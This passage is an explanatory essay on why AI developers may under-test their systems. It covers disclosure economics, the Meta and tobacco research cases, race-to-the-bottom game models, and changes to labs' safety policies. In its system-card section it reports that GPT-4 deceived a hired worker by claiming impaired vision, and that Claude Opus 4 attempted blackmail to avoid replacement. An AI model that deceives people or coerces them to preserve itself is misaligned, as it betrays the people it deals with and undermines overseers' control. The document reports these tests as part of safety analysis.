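One counterargument is that buyers will treat silence as bad news. Buyers in the table do, and silence costs an untested seller $10 per customer compared with mandatory disclosure. That loss grows as testing becomes more common. If nine in ten sellers had tested, buyers would expect $90 of harm from a silent one. If all sellers had tested, buyers would expect $100, and a seller would gain nothing by hiding a bad result. Economists call this *unravelling*, because each seller with a better result than the silent average has a reason to publish it, until only the worst stay silent.

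Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that a test exists and that most sellers have run it, trusting the published result, and caring about the harm. Even then, it can fail in markets where products differ in several ways and buyers want different things, which Hotz, an economist at Duke University, has studied. A company in such a market may stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing and its product is good, because better-informed buyers shop around more and push down prices for everyone.

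A business choosing a coding assistant can ask each developer for its results on a well-known test, and will be suspicious of any developer that refuses. This pressure probably explains many published results. But before April 2025, nobody stopped using ChatGPT because OpenAI had published no test of sycophancy. Most customers did not know such a test was possible, and OpenAI had not run one. Customers are also unlikely to penalize a company for saying nothing about risks to strangers, even if they suspect the worst.

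### Amnesty for companies that look

Environmental regulators have had to deal with this problem for decades. Companies can audit their own factories for breaches of pollution rules, but prosecutors can use the audit report as a list of violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe a two-level problem in which the law has to encourage a company both to look for violations and to correct them. A heavy fine for known violations encourages a company to correct them but also discourages it from looking.

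Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or reduced the punitive part of its fines for companies that discover a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. The agency can still recover any money they saved by breaking the rule, so that they don't profit from the violation.

An amnesty for companies that test does little unless companies that don't test face serious enough consequences. In the example above, the company that faced a $20m repair and $10m in claims over earlier versions would test if the law spared it those claims, though the victims would then need another source of compensation. The company with a $40m repair would have no reason to test even with an amnesty, because it expects to pay only $30m for a fault it doesn't know about.

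### Tobacco and the closed laboratory

Tobacco companies are better known for hiding research than for avoiding it. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that the companies had data showing their products were harmful but concealed it and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years.

At least one of them also stopped an inquiry. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested it was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the work, and in 1984 it closed his laboratory. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that a manager had explained that the laboratory was producing information that could hurt the company in litigation.

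The company closed the laboratory only after experiments on rats had produced unwelcome results. There are few documented examples of companies avoiding such knowledge by never starting a study, because they rarely leave records of the studies they chose not to run.

### Meta's research as evidence against it

Facebook's owner, Meta, has left a fuller record because courts have unsealed so much of it. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. American Bazaar reports that, according to court filings by US school districts, Meta ended the research after finding this causal evidence of harm. Meta has said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection is reasonable, since people who give up Facebook for an experiment may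 well expect to feel better, but it could also have been a reason to run a better study.

On 14 September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Meta's own research into Instagram and teenage girls, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an email to senior colleagues that recent events had made him wonder whether to change the company's approach to such research, according to *The Verge*'s report *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

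Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with Apple, which "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes him as saying that Apple had not created "a staff or plethora of studies" and that its approach had worked surprisingly well. He also complained that Meta faced more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made it look as if its platforms had more of it. 9to5Mac objects that the comparison is weak because Apple does not run a social network. Even so, his remarks illustrate the incentive, because a company that measures a harm can look worse than one that doesn't.

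The email shows that Zuckerberg considered doing less research after the leak, but not that Meta did less. *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*, a brief summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, lists the options as centralising access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams, and reports that executives favoured centralising. Meta said in a statement carried by Digitpatrox that it still uses what it learns to make improvements, such as accounts with built-in protections for teenagers.

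Meta's studies later became important evidence in court. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and kept quiet about their sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing apps that a young woman had used compulsively since childhood. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jurors concluded executives had known the apps were addictive.

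| Date in 2026 | Decision | What Meta must pay | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury verdict | $375m | Said it would appeal |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury verdict | $4.2m of $6m | Appealed in July |
| 6 August | New Mexico judge's order | $567m | Said it would appeal |
| 26 August | Settlement with 47 states | $17bn over ten years | Denies wrongdoing |

The trial judge in Los Angeles refused to set aside the jury verdict against Meta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors in the state (Los Angeles Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026).

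Meta's $17bn settlement with the states ended a federal trial soon after it began (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), though it still needed the judge's approval (DT Next, *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*, 2026). The states had alleged that Meta's research linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and worries about body image while the company played down these risks in public. No court ruled on that allegation, and the states also accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children and of collecting their data illegally, so nobody can say how much of the $17bn Meta agreed to pay because of the research.

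A cautious executive might conclude from these cases that it is safer not to employ researchers. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, writes that such research "can become a liability". Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, believed that Meta's own findings contradicted the picture it gave the public. This suggests that a company could also avoid the same trouble by no longer making public claims that its research contradicts. The New Mexico jury objected to Meta's false or misleading statements as well as to the harm.

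Ignorance would not have protected Meta completely. State investigators in New Mexico gathered evidence without any internal study by opening accounts while posing as children, recording the sexual solicitations they received, and watching how Meta responded. But undercover investigators can't easily determine whether Instagram makes millions of teenagers more anxious, and Meta is better placed than anyone to find out.

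It is harder to establish whether companies now do less internal research. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* summarises Boland's view that Meta's researchers once worked with relative freedom and no longer seem to. It adds that some technology companies have cut internal safety research teams and restricted outside academics' access. Boland no longer works at Meta, and companies cut teams for many reasons, including cost. A count of studies begun before and after the 2021 leak would be much better evidence, but only Meta could easily provide one.

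In testimony recorded before the New Mexico trial, Zuckerberg played down many of Meta's own studies (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*). He may have been right about some of them, because internal research is often quick and rough. But a lawyer can present a preliminary finding from a small survey as if the whole company had believed it, so even a careful company with nothing to hide may want its researchers to write less down.

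### How AI developers can avoid bad news

Anderljung and colleagues write that AI developers may have incentives to "put blinders on and remain unaware of significant issues", but they document no case of this. They add that even a developer making an honest effort would probably miss important flaws, because a model can behave in so many ways. That makes wilful ignorance hard to prove, since a developer that avoided finding a flaw would have no record of it, and neither would one that overlooked it.

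AI companies face legal claims about the design of their chatbots that resemble the claims against Meta. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, asks whether the Los Angeles verdict against Meta is a sign of what awaits them. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* argues that if courts treat internal studies of harm as liabilities, companies may become less willing to examine such harm openly. Neither article gives evidence that an AI developer has cancelled a study for this reason.

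An AI developer would struggle to remain as ignorant as Apple supposedly did. It has to test a model's abilities in order to sell it, and the same tests can reveal dangers. A company that measures how well its model finds bugs in software also learns something about how well the model could attack software. A developer can more easily avoid learning about slow effects on people, such as whether lonely users become dependent on a chatbot, because the product can sell well without anyone studying them. The research that got Meta into trouble was about effects of this kind.

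A developer can also run a test that it expects to pass. *Test Design*, a paper on the economics of certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Buyers learn from such a test that a product met a threshold, but not by how much. *Test Design* concludes that society would gain if a planner raised the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues give a cruder example from Volkswagen, which designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. They want people who examine AI models to have an incentive to find faults, and to go beyond testing for risks already known.

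### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

The best-known dispute over critical research inside an AI company concerns a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from internet text, and write fluently enough for people to mistake their output for understanding. Gebru helped lead the AI ethics team at Google, which was building such models.

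In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. By her account, she asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google cut off her access on 2 December, while she was on holiday. She says Google fired her.

Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper did not meet Google's standard because it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had only checked his own papers for sensitive material, not for the quality of the literature review.

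Even if Dean's criticism was correct, it might not explain Google's reaction, because an incomplete literature review is normally a reason to revise a paper. Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. This makes it less likely that the dispute was only about a deadline.

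Google's objection did not suppress the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and became one of the most cited criticisms of language models. The paper drew mainly on published research and revealed no secret test results, so the dispute is better evidence of a company's reluctance to publish criticism than of its reluctance to look for faults. But the two are connected, because researchers who expect trouble for publishing on a subject have a good reason to choose another one.

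### Why developers publish bad results anyway

The theory so far does not easily explain system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what went wrong. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes a test in which the model told a worker hired online that it had impaired vision, to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model was given fictional information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. A company determined to avoid embarrassment would not have designed that test or published the result.

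One possible explanation comes from Polinsky and Shavell's model. A result is worth publishing when it is better than what buyers would infer from silence. In the example above, a seller announces $60 of harm because buyers would otherwise assume $70. Business customers and governments now expect system cards from leading developers, so publishing no card might look worse than publishing one that reports a blackmail attempt.

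The developer may also expect outsiders to find the fault soon after release. If so, publishing first gets it credit for candour and lets it explain the circumstances. If the only person the model harmed was a fictional engineer in a test, there is no real victim who could sue. Publishing can also help recruit safety researchers, who tend to avoid employers that suppress their work, and a model that schemes convincingly can seem impressively intelligent to some readers.

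All this gives developers a real incentive to look for certain faults, particularly dramatic ones that appear in artificial tests before anyone has been hurt. They have less incentive to look for evidence that a product already on sale is harming its users, because a finding could help plaintiffs and a fix might reduce use. Developers mostly choose what goes into a system card, so readers can't tell which tests a company considered and decided not to run.

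## How competition raises the cost of checking

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* begins with a developer that is certain to release its system first, however long it spends on testing. This developer would make its system about as safe as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to, because a safer system sells for more and leads to fewer lawsuits. Askell and colleagues then argue that competition can weaken this incentive even if customers, courts and regulators behave exactly as before, because time spent on testing could let a rival release first.

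Suppose a two-month evaluation costs $2m in salaries and computing power, and delays the release of a model that would earn $480m over its life. Without a rival, the developer earns the same money two months later, which costs it about $8m at an interest rate of 10% a year. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime and permanently keeps a quarter of the customers, the delay costs about $120m more. Competition thus raises the total cost of the evaluation from about $10m to about $130m without changing how useful it is.

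A company can shorten some of the delay by spending money to hire more testers or run more tests at once. But developers still have to find a fault, fix it and test again, and more chips won't make a fault appear sooner if it shows only after an agent has run for days.

How much a company loses from a delay depends on how much it gains by being early. According to Askell and colleagues, an early company can keep its methods secret, win customers who later find it hard to switch, and secure chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. Later companies can build on the leader's research, see what buyers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and some economists think these advantages often matter more. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not as a forecast.

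Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they rarely compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that drug makers need approval before they can sell, while most AI applications need little or none. An approval rule removes the advantage of skipping tests, because a company that skips them can't sell its product. Without such a rule, competition can favor speed over safety. For example, financial firms adopted high-speed automated trading before markets had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to sudden crashes.

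### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release models that compete for a prize of 100, and each can test its model or skip testing. If both make the same choice, they release together and get 50 each. If only one skips testing, it releases earlier and gets 80, and the other gets 20. Each untested release has a separate 10% chance of causing an accident, which might frighten customers away from AI altogether. Each company loses 100 whether there are one or two accidents.

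| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50 each | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| A skips testing | A gets 70, B gets 10 | 31 each |

If both companies skip the checks, the chance of at least one accident is 19%, so each expects 50 − 19 = 31. If only one skips them, it expects 80 − 10 = 70, and its rival expects 20 − 10 = 10.

Company A does better by skipping safety tests, whether or not company B runs them. Its payoff from skipping is 70 instead of 50 if B tests, and 31 instead of 10 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 31, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. Askell and colleagues call such a situation a collective action problem.

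The test itself is free in this game, but it delays the company that runs it. That company gives up 30 of the prize because of the delay, and lowers its own expected accident losses by 10 if its rival tests or by 9 if its rival skips. The delay therefore leads both companies to skip testing, even though they know the exact risk and the test works perfectly.

Now suppose that a company that causes an accident suffers an additional loss that its rival does not share. If this loss is above 210, each company does better by testing, whether or not its rival does. If it is between 200 and 210, each company tests only if it expects the other to test.

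Damage to reputation, which the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggested might encourage care in the long run, could be a loss of this kind. In the game, the damage would have to exceed twice the whole prize. A loss that large is possible, because a company that hopes to sell models for decades can lose far more than the profit from one release. But if the public could trace only half of all accidents to the right company, the loss would have to exceed 420.

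Each company would also test, regardless of what the other did, if an accident cost both of them more than about 333, even with no extra loss for the company that caused it. If the cost were between 300 and 333, each would test only if it expected the other to. The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, so an accident that cost the public a further 10,000 would not change either company's choice.

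Competition can reduce companies' profits but help their customers, as in the price war that Askell and colleagues give as an example. In Tsoy's model, competition between the businesses that deploy an AI system can even increase care. Skipping tests differs from cutting prices because customers and strangers bear part of the added risk.

### More rivals and better information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. In the harshest version, each team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. If skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

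| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's skill | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing how skilled the others are. If everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill, the highest safety level at which the leader is sure to win is 0.3. Above that level, the second-place team could win by dropping all its precautions. The average gap between the two best teams shrinks from a third of the skill scale with two teams to a sixth with five.

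These teams choose once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge about AI safety grows at a fixed rate, and AI can advance faster than that. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

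Full-speed progress raises a company's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of full speed. In the simplest case, the annual risk is a constant h whenever AI is ahead of safety. If the companies start level with each other and with safety knowledge, there are three possibilities:

- If h < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. (*Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety knowledge, and in an equilibrium neither company gains by changing its own behaviour alone.)
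- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and g is one half, so the two boundaries are 5% and 15% a year. At a risk of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, a future of mutual pacing is worth ten times current annual profit to each company, and a future of mutual racing is worth about 6.7 times, so both would rather pace. But a company that slows down while its rival races gives up 15% a year in profit growth to avoid a risk of 10%, so it races too.

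The same pattern appeared in the two-company game when an accident cost both companies between 300 and 333. In that range, a company that expects its rival to be careful has enough reason to be careful itself.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rose from one half to 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 6%. However, neither company pays for safety research or decides how much to do. Pacing is harder to start if the companies have already gone far beyond what they know how to make safe, because the leader may then prefer to keep racing.

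Secrecy makes pacing harder. While a company uses a new model only internally, its rivals may not know how good it is. The company could therefore break an agreement to pace and build a lead before anyone noticed. In the example above, at a risk of 6% a year, pacing survives only if rivals discover hidden progress within about a year. At 5.5%, they have to discover it within about six months.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this result, but the two models differ in what competitors learn and when. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are and then make one irreversible choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond, so each knows that cheating may provoke a race.

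In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce another model, in which a company that stops developing can't start again.

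If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where going further would not benefit them even if the rival did not advance. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each company thinks it sufficiently likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

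Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what a company loses by letting its rival stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both companies stop early, and a larger improvement can restore it.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The companies favour speed more when the industry's resources are split among more of them. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Askell and colleagues had described how this could happen, in that a company may think its own system is worse than no system at all but release it anyway because it expects a rival's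 to be worse still.

### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its computing power among the same uses as the single lab in his paper on safety research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

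Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the *cumulative hazard*, the monthly risks added together, before a lab will accept it. A common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, to maximise their joint payoff, requires a reduction of r. A racing lab requires:

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs (Gan uses 3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (0.5). With these values, a month's delay is worthwhile under the common rule if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, but a racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. A month of testing that reduced the hazard by 5 points would achieve 20 times the reduction needed to justify the delay for the three labs together, but none of them would do it alone.

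The racing lab's demand has two parts. The first is 0.75 points, which is three times r because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
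| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first three rows assume that another lab adds no danger when all labs keep the same pace. The extra risk comes from each lab's stronger reason to hurry.

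If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the prize, and in some versions of the model they speed up when one lab slows slightly.

Competition between labs would cancel much of the benefit of more safety research. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would also push harder to build stronger models, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, it would be 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would leave the incentive to race unchanged.

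These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on stronger models, then calculated how strong the contest must be to explain that share. The contest's large role therefore results partly from this assumption.

If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would produce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although their questions don't cover this scenario. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because the direction depends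 only on a shared danger and a reward for arriving first.

### People and language models in the race

The models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It paired 338 participants, recruited online, as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

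The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

At a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 5, so choosing Safe was worthwhile only if the other player did the same. Even in this group, participants often chose Unsafe.

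The results did not support either of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

A search for other patterns found that, for a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

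This experiment gives the race models limited support. Its results are exploratory and need repeating, and the analysis can't show that one player's choice caused the other's. All the players faced a rival, so the experiment did not compare racing with working alone. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident can hurt competitors and strangers. Unlike AI companies, people playing online for small sums have no board, engineers or reputation to consider.

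Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and added races with up to five players. The models did not share a strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe about equally often overall, yet respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even though the game was the same. These results are a reason to distrust simulations that use language models to predict what AI companies will do.

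### Competitors in the companies' own rules

AI companies have addressed competitive pressure in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

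OpenAI's reason was that a safeguard achieves less when a dangerous system is already available elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, since a criminal refused by one chatbot can turn to another. It is much weaker for accidents, because a model that damages computer systems without being instructed to adds to the danger regardless of what other companies have released. In the two-company game, a company's testing prevents almost as much expected loss when its rival skips testing (9) as when its rival tests (10).

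The clause also lets OpenAI lower its safety standards to just above those of its least careful competitor. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, although it would have to announce the decision.

Such a clause might also deter rivals from releasing something unsafe, if they know OpenAI will respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a race similarly keeps both companies pacing themselves. But OpenAI's threat works only if its response would hurt the rival, and a small developer with little to lose may not care.

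Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and ability to study the most advanced models. The race models partly support this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In Gan's scenario, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

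But a quarter is still a large benefit. In that scenario, one lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Society would get most of that benefit, while the lab that paused would bear most of the burden. So Anthropic's argument is better at explaining why a company won't pause alone than at proving that pausing alone would be useless.

Making a pause depend on having a significant lead also weakens the promise in a close race, when no company has such a lead and each has the strongest reason to cut its testing. Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead, particularly if their best models are still secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026, so the title of a report on the change by Transformer, a publication about AI, was too sweeping: *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). But those pauses were voluntary, and the companies could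 have decided against them.

### Asking everyone to slow down

If no company wants to slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Such tools are needed because nobody can enforce an agreement on speed without a way to check how fast each company is moving.

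Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He wanted to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also voiced support for pacing.

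The offer of evaluators is useful even though it limits nobody's speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing fails when a company can hide its progress for too long. They point out that an evaluator inside the company shortens that time, and name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluator sees. An evaluator who reports only to the company may improve its safety work but gives rivals no reason to trust the company.

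A company gives up very little by supporting a joint slowdown until the others agree. In the two-company game, both companies would sincerely say they want everyone to test, because each would get 50 instead of 31. Both would then skip testing. A reader therefore can't tell from the leaders' statements alone whether they reflect an honest wish to slow down or a plan to keep racing.

Two critics, the technology writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. This concern is serious because pacing would benefit the companies even if it did nothing for the public. In the earlier example, pacing raised each company's value from about 6.7 years of current profit to ten years. A slowdown that also kept new developers out would add to that gain.

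In the same calculation, part of the companies' gain comes from avoiding a disaster that would hurt other people too. But their profit alone doesn't show whether the public benefits. That depends on what the companies do with the extra time, and on whether they agree only on safety and the pace of research or also on prices. Gan suggests that competition law should distinguish between these kinds of agreement, but does not claim that an exemption for the first kind would be harmless.

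Others, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. The same reasoning leads each company in the game to skip testing. The argument is weaker against an agreement that binds all the main developers, provided they can detect cheating in time. An agreement among only American companies would leave foreign developers free to continue, and their progress may be harder to observe.

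## What AI companies have done when checking was costly

If AI companies gain little from checking their systems, they are likely to check less when checking becomes expensive. Their conduct since 2023 is a rough test of this, because several have had to choose between safety work and an earlier release. The test is rough because outsiders see only part of what a company does, and managers may support safety work out of conviction as well as self-interest.

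### Computing power, staff and testing time

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on *superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Unlike most safety promises, this one included a number that outsiders could try to check.

OpenAI's 20% figure left the team's actual share of computing power unclear. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, a team with a fixed 20 units would have 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. If OpenAI meant one year's use of those 20 units, spread over four years, the share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

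In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing about six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". If the report is right, OpenAI broke its promise where keeping it would have been hardest, since customers and other researchers wanted the same chips.

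Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that around half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August 2024, leaving 16 of about 30. His estimate doesn't include the many employees who deal with everyday misuse of ChatGPT.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company disbanded the team he led, which studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Two years earlier he had co-written the OpenAI post that promised safety research even where it conflicted with commercial value. In his farewell post he wrote that AI companies do not give safety the attention it deserves by default, partly because of "a misalignment between private and societal interests" and partly because it is hard to make safety promises that others can verify.

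Brundage wrote that companies cut corners in dealing with both catastrophic risks and AI systems that make up facts. Customers notice made-up facts, so his complaint suggests that companies sometimes neglect even faults that lose them business. But he was writing about the whole industry and gave no measurements, and OpenAI offered funding and computing power for his later work.

Testing time seems to have shrunk as well. According to Meyer, OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

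Suppose steady testing has a 50% chance of finding a fault within two months. Six months of testing would find it about 88% of the time, and nine days about 10% of the time. If automation made the search ten times as fast, nine days would find it about 65% of the time. OpenAI's reply could therefore be correct for faults that a program can look for, but the shorter schedule could still miss faults that take a person weeks to notice.

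AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so little is known about what any of this costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95bn for the first half of 2026. If 5% of that went to safety, the share Gan assumes in his model, the amount would be about $450m; at 1%, it would be about $90m. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, and the answer would also depend on whether Anthropic counts training that makes a model both safer and more useful as safety spending.

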